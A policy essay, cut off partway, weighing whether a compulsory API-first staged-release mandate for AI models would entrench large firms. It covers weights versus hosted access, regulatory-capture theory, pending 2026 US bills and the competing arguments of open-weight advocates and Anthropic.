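# Would compulsory staged release of AI models favour large firms? Incumbent advantage, compliance costs and regulatory capture

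## What a staged-release mandate is and what capture means

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps. The practice dates from 2019, when OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four versions, smallest first, over about nine months. In a newer form, a developer first lets people use the model on its own servers, watches what they do with it, and publishes it for download later, if at all.

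A staged-release mandate would turn the voluntary practice of staged release into a legal duty. Supporters see it as an inexpensive precaution against an irreversible mistake, while critics say it would suit companies that already run large server fleets and employ lobbyists, and would hurt startups and developers who give their models away. The critics are making two claims, that the rule would help large firms and that large firms would have shaped it to do so. These claims need different evidence, because a rule can help large firms even if nobody designed it for that purpose.

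### Weights, hosted access and open release

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions or trillions of them. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with the files and enough suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

Most commercial developers keep those files private and sell access through an API, which sends a user's request to the developer's machines and returns only the answer. Since every request passes through those machines, the developer can log and filter requests, limit how many each customer sends, close abusive accounts, or replace the model overnight with a corrected version.

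Open-weight release means putting a model's weights up for download. In a draft statute on AI, the policy analyst Dean W. Ball distinguishes it from open-source release, in which the developer also supplies the code and training data under a recognised open licence, and from "hosted inference", in which users reach the model through an API or user interface. The difference between open-weight and open-source release matters little in this dispute, because the developer loses control of the model once the weights are published.

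A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. In 2023 Meta meant to share its model LLaMA only with approved researchers, but within about two weeks someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove the copies already in circulation. Downloaded weights come without the filters that a developer can run around a hosted model. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples), and a modest amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals that the developer trained in. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a repaired version, people who kept the flawed one can go on using it. Developers can enforce licence terms and prosecutors can bring charges for misuse, but neither removes the copies people already have.

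The whole technical argument for staging is that a developer who hosts a model this year can still publish its weights next year. This makes staged release a risk management measure, which Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, define as something designed to lower risk, alone or together with other measures. Usually the developer opens the API to a small group, then to the public, and looks for misuse and for prompts that get round the safeguards. The developer then does further safety training before deciding whether to publish the weights. Gipiškis and colleagues describe safety engineering as a loop that continues after a product reaches the market. While the model is hosted, each round of changes reaches every user. After the weights are published, the developer can keep learning about the model but can no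 longer change the copies.

A small calculation shows when the wait is worth having. Let *b* be the public benefit of publishing the weights, *H* the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous, *p* the chance that it is, *q* the chance that the hosted stage exposes the danger, and *d* the cost of the delay. Publishing at once is worth *b* − *pH*. Waiting costs *d*, but with probability *pq* the developer discovers the danger in time, holds the weights back, and so avoids *H* while giving up *b*. Waiting is therefore the better choice when

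*pq*(*H* − *b*) > *d*.

Most disagreement over staged release is about the values of these variables. *H* should include only the marginal risk, which is the danger this release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, so it shrinks if an equally capable model is already available for download. The value of *q* is also uncertain, because API users usually cannot alter the weights as downloaders can, and a hosted stage may therefore reveal little about what altered copies will do. Finally, *d* varies between developers, since a compulsory hosted stage adds almost no cost for a firm that was going to host its model anyway, while a developer with no servers has to pay for all of it.

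Gipiškis and colleagues also separate the description of a measure from any advice on when to use it, and they warn that some measures create new risks. A mandate instead requires staged release from every developer it covers, whatever the values of *p*, *q* and *d* in the particular case.

### Three rules that people confuse

People arguing about "release rules" often fail to distinguish between an API-first stage, pre-release review and licensing, though the three impose costs in different places and give the government different powers. Definitions are also a practical problem for legislators. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU AI Act and voluntary company frameworks, lists disagreement over terms and scope among the things that have held up legislation in the past.

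A compulsory API-first stage requires a developer to offer a model through a hosted service for some period before publishing the weights. The rule need not involve an inspector. In its simplest form, a developer could open an API without anyone's permission and publish the weights when the period ended. The developer would still need a working service, with servers, staff to monitor them, and customers or testers to use it.

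In a pre-release review, a government body or an approved outside organisation tests a model before launch and reports its findings. The developer must give the examiners access but does not have to run a public service, and after the review it may publish the weights on launch day. The reviewer may also have no power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a proposed framework centred on mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Under that proposal, CAISI could not block a deployment, and a developer could release its model if the evaluators ran out of time. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

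Under licensing, releasing a model is unlawful until a regulator permits it, and the developer has to make the case for release. An emergency power to halt a model can also stop a launch, but it is weaker than licensing because the developer may proceed unless the government acts, and the government has to give its reasons.

A legislature can combine the three, for example by licensing the hosted launch, requiring a year of API access, and then requiring a second licence for the weights. But a finding about one does not carry over to the others. Evidence that licensing reduces entry into a trade is little help in predicting the effects of a 60-day hosted stage with no inspector. Similarly, evidence that a short review costs developers little does not show what it would cost them to run servers for a year.

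### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute requiring any of the three for frontier models. The main public document is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that 30 days is the maximum period of access, not a waiting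 period, and a launch needs no approval. Practice may since have gone beyond the June text. In September the White House added a second order and an accord with industry, which the vice president presented as working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Yet *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes required approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach, although the White House has not published the framework behind it.

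Three bills would write review into law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan has since revised it. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers above certain size thresholds would publish and follow a safety framework, and private assessors, licensed by the government, would check the largest of them. The July version gave the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to restrict a model, with the burden of justifying the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026).
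- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December. This is the licensing bill: a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It too relies on independent assessors.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before deployment, including deployment within the company itself. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

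None has passed, and a new Congress convenes in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce their bills again.

Hashim and colleagues mention no compulsory hosted period in any of these bills. The closest provision is the definition of "deploy" in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, which covers an API as well as a download. Releasing the weights can then count as a "substantial modification", a significant change in how the model is deployed that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill thus treats hosted access and published weights as separate events with separate risks. It can require an assessment when weights are released, but it doesn't require developers to offer hosted access first.

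No country or American state appears to have enacted a law that requires developers to offer a model through hosted access before releasing its weights. The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its voluntary code of practice lists staged access, including withholding the weights at first, as an example of a mitigation. China requires providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities, but this duty applies to the service and does not prescribe an order of release. Nobody can therefore measure how an API-first mandate has affected competition. The evidence has to come indirectly,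 from what voluntary staging costs, how other compulsory rules have affected small firms, and how AI companies behave when governments write rules for them.

### Capture, and advantage without capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture starts with the economist George Stigler's article *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler proposed that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit, whereas economists had often treated it as a remedy for market failure that sometimes went wrong. An industry might want the state to provide direct subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, help it against substitute products, or fix prices. A few firms that each stand to gain millions will organise and lobby, while the millions of people who each lose a few dollars will not find it worthwhile even to learn about the rule. Stigler tested his theory partly on the weight limits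 that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railway hauls were longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways.

An API-first rule fits two items on that list, since it could slow new entrants and delay a substitute for paid APIs, the free download. This fit doesn't prove capture, because Stigler's approach relies heavily on asking who gained, and by that test almost any rule with a fixed cost looks as if large firms were behind it.

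Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They say capture happens when a regulated industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. According to Carpenter, anyone trying to demonstrate capture fully must first state what the public interest would have required, in a form others can dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from that and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

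Much of the evidence cited in arguments about AI fails this test. A company's letter in favour of licensing shows that the company wanted licensing, but not that the public lost by it, because a firm and the public can want the same rule. Figures showing that small developers left the market after a rule came in establish harm to competition, but not who brought the rule about or whether its safety benefits outweighed that harm.

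Incumbent advantage means only that a rule improves the position of established firms against their rivals, whether or not they sought it. A rule could involve incumbent advantage, capture, both or neither, which gives four hypothetical cases.

| | Industry bent the rule away from the public interest | Industry did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Large firms gain on small rivals** | Companies that sell API access lobby for a year-long hosted stage. Officials have no safety reason for the length but adopt it, and open-weight startups give up. | Officials impose a hosted stage on good evidence of danger, over the objections of large firms, which own servers already and gain anyway. |
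| **Large firms do not gain on small rivals** | Developers of every size jointly obtain a review with too few staff and no power to stop a launch. The public carries the risk. | Officials require a hosted stage and pay for shared servers, so small developers lose no ground. |

The lower left cell covers what Carpenter calls "corrosive capture", in which firms make a regulation weaker than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. It is easy to overlook because discussions of capture in AI policy usually assume that the captured rule will be strict. A company that wanted to escape oversight would have more use for corrosive capture than for a barrier to entry, so the absence of a mandate is not evidence that regulators are free of industry influence.

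Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the regulation still does net good, though less than it should. Evidence that large AI firms shaped an API-first rule in their own favour is therefore not enough to show that the legislature should repeal it. If the capture is weak, amending the rule may be better.

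*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) gives the standard explanation of why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. A firm can profit from an increase in its own costs if its rivals' costs go up by more, because the rivals then raise their prices or cut their output, and the market price rises. Suppose a rule adds one cent to a large host's cost of serving a request and five cents to that of its smaller competitors, and the price goes up by four cents. The large host then earns three cents more on every request it keeps. It gains without selling at a loss, as it would in a price war, and without needing its rivals to go out of business.

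This fits an API-first stage closely but not exactly. Setting up a hosted service is largely a fixed cost, and a fixed cost does not by itself raise the price that surviving firms charge. It has its effect by deterring some developers from entering the market or publishing their models. The developer of a free open-weight model has no price to raise, but a hosted stage would delay other companies from downloading the model and selling access to it more cheaply than the incumbents do. During that stage, the incumbents' paid services would face one fewer competitor, and the incumbents would benefit even if they had campaigned against the rule.

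## The case that API-first rules entrench large firms

Closed developers, which keep their weights private and sell access to their models, already do most of what an API-first rule would require, while open-weight developers would have to change how they release. Critics base five arguments on this difference. They say the rule would require developers to run servers, invite duties that only a host can carry out, delay open models, lead customers to build on hosted services in the meantime, and treat closed firms' existing practices as the definition of safety. Some of these arguments are specific to a hosted stage, while others would apply to nearly any AI regulation.

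Ben Brooks set out much of the case in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, so he is defending a kind of developer that once employed him. He wrote the article soon after OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in half a decade. OpenAI had approved that release partly because the model was less capable than the best closed models, including its own GPT-5, which came out two days later. Meta had delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might put future ones behind paywalls. Brooks took these decisions as signs of an unspoken consensus that open models should be less capable than the best closed ones, and he warned against regulation that would reinforce it.

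Brooks would accept some pre-release obligations. If necessary, he writes, governments could require frontier developers to obtain a third-party evaluation before release, share the findings with public testing bodies and document their reasons for releasing. He objects to keeping weights behind a paywall on weak evidence of danger.

### Running a service

A developer can publish weights by uploading files to a public site, and whoever downloads them supplies the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on what people need to use a released model, includes the computing infrastructure that serves the weights. An API-first rule would move that expense from users to the developer during the API stage.

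A newcomer may find it harder to attract users than to obtain servers. People who choose open-weight models often want to alter the model or keep confidential data on their own machines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists both among the distinctive properties of open release and points to health care and finance as fields where local use matters. Such customers have little reason to sign up for a temporary hosted service. A company that already has many API users can offer them a new model on the first day.

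Many open-weight developers do run servers, however. Most leading Chinese open models also come with an API, sometimes a much cheaper one, according to Techdirt (2026), a technology-policy blog that otherwise sides with the critics. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has voluntarily proposed staged release. SmarterX describes the lab's plan as a progression from monitored APIs to full release of the weights, with access widening only when the evidence supports it.

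A developer without servers could also rent them. Kapoor and colleagues mention hosting platforms, such as Together and Amazon Bedrock, that run open models for paying customers. The hosting argument therefore holds only if the rule covers developers with no service of their own and either prevents them from renting or leaves them with a bill they cannot easily afford. Hosting would also give the developer user feedback and interaction logs, which closed developers use to improve their models and open ones generally lack.

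Of the five arguments, this is the one most clearly about a hosted stage, since a pre-release review involves no public service.

### Duties that assume control

Brooks's central legal point concerns custody, or continuing control over a model and its use. A closed developer can comply with export controls, licensing conditions or a vague liability standard by changing what its own servers do. An open-weight developer loses that control once it publishes the weights, yet the same law may hold it responsible for what others do with the model.

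Other companies could restore only a little of that control. Firms that host open models for paying customers know which models they are running, so they could help with some monitoring, as Kapoor and colleagues suggest. But these firms cannot see a copy on somebody's own computer.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, predicts that proposals for an AI version of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, would lead to compulsory rules. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) summarises a podcast in which he says such a body would begin with voluntary standards and pre-release tests, which legislators would later make compulsory. Regulators could then demand the same safeguards from open and closed models. Open models would fail to meet them, he argues, because nobody can centrally monitor an open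 model, roll it back or withdraw it, and the government could then shut them off.

Sacks has commercial and political interests. His firm, Craft Ventures, has invested in startups including Airbnb, Reddit and the defence company Anduril, as Fortune (2025) reports, and he held a fundraiser for Donald Trump before joining the administration. Startup investors generally do better when young companies can get capable models cheaply. That gives Sacks a reason to dislike the rule, but it doesn't affect whether he is right about withdrawal.

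Closed developers have suggested duties of the kind he fears. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out options for giving a government agency power over unsafe models, including, in extreme cases, the power to make a developer restrict the use of a model it has already deployed. Anthropic could do that from its own servers. An open-weight developer could take down its download page and ask other sites to do the same, but this would not fully restrict the model's use. The framework also recommends a security programme to protect weights from theft, which makes little sense for weights the developer has given away.

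The framework would not reach most startups. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Large companies that publish weights could meet those tests. Brooks argues that under exemptions of this sort, a developer whose open model grows past the threshold moves from no obligations to uncertain liability, with no clear way to comply, and may decide to stay small or keep the weights private.

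Whether the custody argument holds depends on who must perform the duty, and when. The essay *Responsibility follows control* compares AI with road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass tests and bars can lose their licences. Each rule binds whoever controls the relevant decision. On the same principle, an open-weight developer would answer for testing its model before publication, and a hosting company would answer for monitoring its own customers. Nobody would monitor people who run the model at home. Open developers can comply if the legislature accepts that gap. If it considers the model too dangerous for that, it has to forbid publication, however the duties are drafted.

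A hosted stage postpones this problem rather than creating it, because the developer keeps control of the model until the stage ends. If the developer must then show that it could still withdraw the model after publication, no open-weight model can pass, and the temporary stage becomes a permanent ban on releasing weights. A rule avoids this objection if it ends on a fixed date and imposes no later duties that require control of the model. The argument is therefore mainly against continuing duties, including liability rules that do not mention APIs.

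### What waiting costs an open model

A closed firm loses no sales during a hosted stage because it sells hosted access, but an open-weight developer has to hold back its main product while newer models overtake it.

Suppose that the commercial value of a model halves every six months. If the developer publishes the weights after *s* months, the share of the original value that remains is

2^(−*s*/6).

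If the value halves every six months, a two-month stage leaves about 79% of it, a six-month stage leaves half, and a year-long stage leaves a quarter. The six-month figure is an assumption, but with any steady decline the harm depends heavily on the length of the stage. Critics who treat a 60-day wait and a year's wait as equal threats are therefore overstating one of them.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites the UK AI Security Institute's July estimate that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the general gap at about six months and says it has been stable for several years. If developers now publish as soon as a model is ready, a compulsory six-month stage would widen a gap of four to seven months to one of ten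 to thirteen. Customers would then be choosing between a paid service and a free download that is about a year behind it.

That calculation holds only if the law binds the open models customers would otherwise use. Most of the capable ones are Chinese, as Hedlin points out, and an American statute can do little to stop a company in China from publishing weights there. Unless the law also kept American businesses from using those weights, customers who wanted a current open model could use a Chinese one. The delayed American developers would then lose customers to foreign open-weight competitors as well as to closed firms at home, and the closed firms would gain less than the argument suggests. Techdirt similarly expects that restrictions on open weights in general would leave the wider open ecosystem dependent on non-American tools.

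Delay also matters less for some uses, such as reproducing research. Kapoor and colleagues note that scientists need lasting access to the particular model used in a study, and that closed developers regularly retire theirs. Year-old weights can therefore be more useful for this than a newer model that may be withdrawn.

Sacks's best-known objection is that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. In August 2026 he accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), who reports the complaint in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on some matters, such as identifying AI-generated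 content.

The DMV objection applies to licensing and to any other review that must finish before launch, because a queue forms when an agency must act on each model and has too few examiners. A fixed hosted period with no inspection creates no queue. Queues also delay closed models, including those of the firms that Sacks accuses of wanting queues. They would favour large firms only if those firms could survive the wait more easily than small ones, which is plausible where the large firm has other products on sale and the startup has a single model.

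### Customers who build in the meantime

Brooks expects that, if open models stay behind the frontier, businesses and public agencies will have to rent their most capable tools from a handful of companies. He calls this "digital feudalism". Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports a similar worry that a few firms offering models through an API would decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models reflect. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026, also presents open weights as protection against dependence on one provider.

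A temporary stage would produce lasting dependence only if customers found it hard to leave afterwards, as some would. A company that only sends prompts to a service can test another model and switch, but one that has customised a model through its provider's tools usually cannot take the result elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues find those tools more restrictive and more costly than working on open weights. If such a company signed a three-year contract during a two-month hosted stage, it would still be bound to the provider long after the stage ended.

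Lock-in also requires that the customer had no acceptable alternative when it made the choice. Earlier open models would remain available throughout, and many developers already build on them. Brooks reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. A bank that wants to sort documents on its own machines can start with one of these and replace it later. Lock-in is a serious risk mainly for work that only the newest models can do, where the lack of an up-to-date open model does push customers toward closed services.

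Customers would depend on large firms even without the hosted stage, but the stage adds to that dependence. Brooks concedes that frontier models need immense capital, that only a few rich firms may be able to build open ones, and that those firms might stop sharing them or attach restrictive licences. Customers who escaped the closed developers could find themselves relying on Meta or Alibaba, which are also large firms, though they would at least hold a copy of the model that nobody could take back.

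### Whose practice counts as safe

Legislators usually base technical safeguards on what careful companies already do, and in frontier AI the most visible careful companies keep their models closed. Brooks complains that developers trying to work out what the law expects have only unsettled standards and customs drawn mainly from closed-source practice.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 involved no hosted stage, but "staged release" now usually describes models that people can reach only through an API, as the online post *Staged release* explains. A legislature that required staged release in that sense would be adopting a closed firm's launch procedure.

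State law has followed industry too. CSIS finds that modest state proposals that mirror industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones won little support. In a post about its compliance with California's frontier-AI law, Anthropic called for a federal transparency framework "enshrining these practices". But the practices it listed include publishing a safety framework and issuing a system card, which summarises a model's tests and safeguards. An open-weight developer can do both. Laws that copy industry practice hurt open developers when the practice depends on hosting the model, as filtering requests and closing accounts do.

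Open-weight developers have not given regulators much of an alternative to copy. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, agree with the critics that existing evaluation methods largely suit closed deployment and miss risks particular to open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four criteria they checked, and most met none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. So the closed firms' practice may become the legal standard partly because nobody has established another. A rule better suited to open models might require developers to alter their own weights before publication, as a malicious user would, and report the results. That rule would also require work that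 most open-weight developers do not appear to be doing now.

Techdirt's objection is broader. It accepts that safety testing is important, but predicts that compulsory testing will turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford, protecting them from competition. The writer acknowledges having long promoted open and locally run models as a way to keep a few giants from controlling the web. The prediction would hold if the expense were mostly fixed and the law exempted no small developers, but Techdirt gives no figures on the expense and does not discuss exemptions. The objection applies to any compulsory test, regardless of when or whether the weights are released, so it counts as much against the pre-release evaluation that Brooks would accept as against a hosted stage.

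### Gaining from a rule and designing it

All five arguments concern a rule's effects, and none depends on a company having wanted the rule. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) says only that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, which is a claim about incumbent advantage. Sacks goes further. According to Kahn, he accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it is using fear of AI to obtain strict rules that it alone could easily meet. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the leading firms and spare smaller ones.

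Brock (2026) reports in *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* that Joe Lonsdale criticised people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI for what he described as efforts to fund outside groups that campaign for stronger regulation. Lonsdale said he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He co-founded Palantir, runs the venture firm 8VC and has backed Anduril, so he has money in companies that AI rules might hurt. He also owns a small stake in Anthropic, so he would profit from the success of a company he was criticising. His remarks were not about a hosted stage. If the funding happened as he described, it would show an attempt to influence policy but would not by itself meet Carpenter's standard for capture.

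Techdirt tries to infer a motive from the content of Anthropic's proposals. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic's Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones. He wrote that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". He also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Techdirt replies that compulsory testing would catch a dangerous capability however the model acquired it, so the crackdown can only serve to hold back cheaper competitors. This ignores Amodei's stated worry that distillation would help authoritarian governments catch up with the United States. Testing would not solve that problem, which is separate from misuse by individuals. Readers may doubt his sincerity, but Techdirt has not shown that the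 measure has no purpose except protection from competition.

Astral Codex Ten, whose author is neutral about open weights, says a few people have proposed policies that might turn out to be incompatible with open-weight AI, but they present this as collateral damage rather than something they want. If that is accurate, the critics could be right about the harm but wrong to think it is intended. Kahn adds that an advantage for large firms does not settle whether a rule is worth having. He thinks the public is better off with food-safety rules, even though restaurant chains probably find them easier to follow than small restaurants do.

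Federal policy in the summer of 2026 did not fit the claim of regulatory capture well. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported in August that the administration's voluntary testing framework applied to the most capable closed American models and exempted American open-weight ones. It seemed most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The exemption does not refute Sacks, who warned about what might follow once such testing became compulsory. But under the voluntary framework, the burden fell on the firms he accused of seeking it, while their American open-weight competitors, including Nvidia, were exempt.

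## The case that a mandate can spare small and open developers

A mandate would reach startups and open-weight developers, as the critics assume, only if its coverage clause included them, and legislators can make that clause as narrow as they like. Supporters of binding AI safety rules say it can exempt small developers. They also argue that a few companies dominate frontier AI because it is expensive to develop, that those companies now largely oversee themselves, and that publishing a model's weights carries a risk that hosting the model does not.

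The main advocates of this view want compulsory testing before release, but none of them asks for an API-first stage. Anyone defending a compulsory API-first stage has to rely on these advocates' arguments, only some of which apply to it.

### What the supporters ask for

Amodei wrote his July 2026 post, which Anthropic published, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. He opposed the ban and asked for compulsory tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means that a model behaves as its developer intends). He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. Nothing in the post would stop a developer from publishing a model's weights the same day it passed the tests.

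Amodei's other proposals also do not include a hosted stage. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, he modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold, and the government could block those that posed unacceptable risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier progress.

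*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo from the centre-left think tank Third Way, comes closer to staged release. It proposes compulsory vetting of frontier models and would keep any that failed off the market. It also calls for tiered release, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first. But the tiers concern who receives a model, and the memo sets no period of API access before a developer may publish weights. An open-weight developer could comply by giving the defenders private copies, though these might leak, as LLaMA's weights did.

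Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to exempting open-weight models from the Trump administration's voluntary reviews. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for the same review whether or not a developer plans to publish the weights, and for a ban on any model that fails. But he considers a general ban on open models "a terrible idea".

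Of these advocates, Amodei has the most obvious commercial interest. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, and it would gain if a rule slowed competitors that give theirs away. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company cannot afford the end of what she calls an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Compulsory tests would also delay Anthropic's own launches, so its interests are mixed, but the potential gain is a good reason to check Amodei's claims about who would bear the burden.

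### Exempting everyone below the frontier

Amodei gave a fuller defence in August, when he replied on X to the investor Gavin Baker, who had criticised him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei rejected what he called Silicon Valley's shorthand, which equates regulation with capture and capture with concentrated power. He wrote that the effect depends on what the regulation consists of. As evidence that Anthropic favours rules that help challengers, he cited two Californian measures that he said completely exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Anthropic supported one of them, the frontier-AI law SB 53, and was ambivalent about the other, an earlier bill called SB 1047.

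That slightly overstates the exemption in SB 53. The law keeps its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, but smaller ones must still report serious incidents if they train a model above its compute threshold. Still, a startup that never trains such a model has no compliance costs, so it isn't affected by the way fixed costs weigh most on small firms.

How long the exemption lasts depends on whether the threshold moves. If a legislature fixed it at the capability of today's best closed model, the leading open-weight models would cross it in four to seven months, assuming they keep to the lag that the UK AI Security Institute estimated for hacking ability. Their developers would then lose the exemption despite being no larger relative to the leaders than they are now.

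Amodei prefers rules that follow the frontier. He wants CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to test frontier models more rigorously than those behind them, and he would adjust the pace of the very best models without constraining the firms catching up. A threshold that moves with the frontier could exempt a follower indefinitely. It could also let a follower release a model this year with little or no testing, and with its weights available for download, even if the model is as dangerous as one that needed strict testing last year. That is acceptable if defenders have since fixed the weaknesses the earlier model exposed, but it may not be for biological weapons, where Amodei expects defences to take years.

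Slowing the leaders would also not help every challenger equally. A firm in tenth place could catch up more easily, but overtaking would be no easier, because at the front it would face the same restraint as the incumbents without their revenue from earlier models.

### Concentration that predates any rule

Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little. In the Brookings Institution working paper *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) conclude from this that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one producer can serve it more cheaply than several. They cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4 and a reported $1.2 billion for the supercomputer that Microsoft built for OpenAI. A new entrant also needs data that large technology companies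 already hold, engineers who already work for the leading firms, and techniques that those firms have become less willing to publish.

None of these barriers depends on a release mandate. The United States had no such mandate in July 2023, when Vipra and Korinek's estimates of visits to commercial chatbots already showed OpenAI clearly in the lead. Behind the frontier, they found a competitive market with many open models. A rule with a high threshold would therefore apply to the part of the market where competition was already thin and exempt the more competitive part.

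A fixed compliance cost also matters less when a model is more expensive to train. If training costs *F* and the rule adds a fixed cost *R*, the cost of entry rises by the fraction *R*/*F*. A hypothetical $2 million compliance cost adds 2% to the cost of a $100 million model but doubles the cost of a $2 million one. A high threshold exempts the developer of the smaller model and gives the developer of the larger one little reason to stay out of the market. However, the calculation leaves out delay, which may hurt an open developer much more than the cost of testing does.

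Amodei makes a related argument from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers use more computing power on them. He thinks AI concentrates power whatever governments do, and that open weights only shift some of that power toward whoever owns the most chips.

Regulation is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of concentration, but an additional barrier could still do harm. Deterring one new competitor does more damage in a market with four serious competitors than in a market with forty. Vipra and Korinek also credit open models with easing concentration, though they warn of added safety risks. A mandate that delayed the best open models would weaken one of the few checks on the market they describe. They also list growing regulatory capture among the possible consequences of concentration. The compute argument may therefore show that a mandate would not be to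 blame for the dominance of a few firms, but it also gives more reason to worry that those firms will shape the mandate in their favour.

The market has changed since 2023 in ways that only partly fit their account. Kahn cites Bloomberg figures showing that Anthropic, which was smaller than OpenAI in 2023, had reached annualised revenue of $65 billion by August 2026. Leadership can evidently change hands, at least among companies able to raise billions. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, posed a sharper challenge. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported in July that it approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. Amodei attributes part of such progress to distillation, which needs far less computing power than training from scratch. Whatever the cause, cheaper entry makes *F* smaller, so any given compliance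 bill becomes a larger share of the remaining barrier. It also enables more small developers to reach a capability-based threshold.

### Binding the firms that now set their own standards

Sexton objects to voluntary review mainly because companies can opt out. He also considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment. A binding rule would not let companies opt out, and it would burden most heavily those with models worth reviewing, most of which are large companies.

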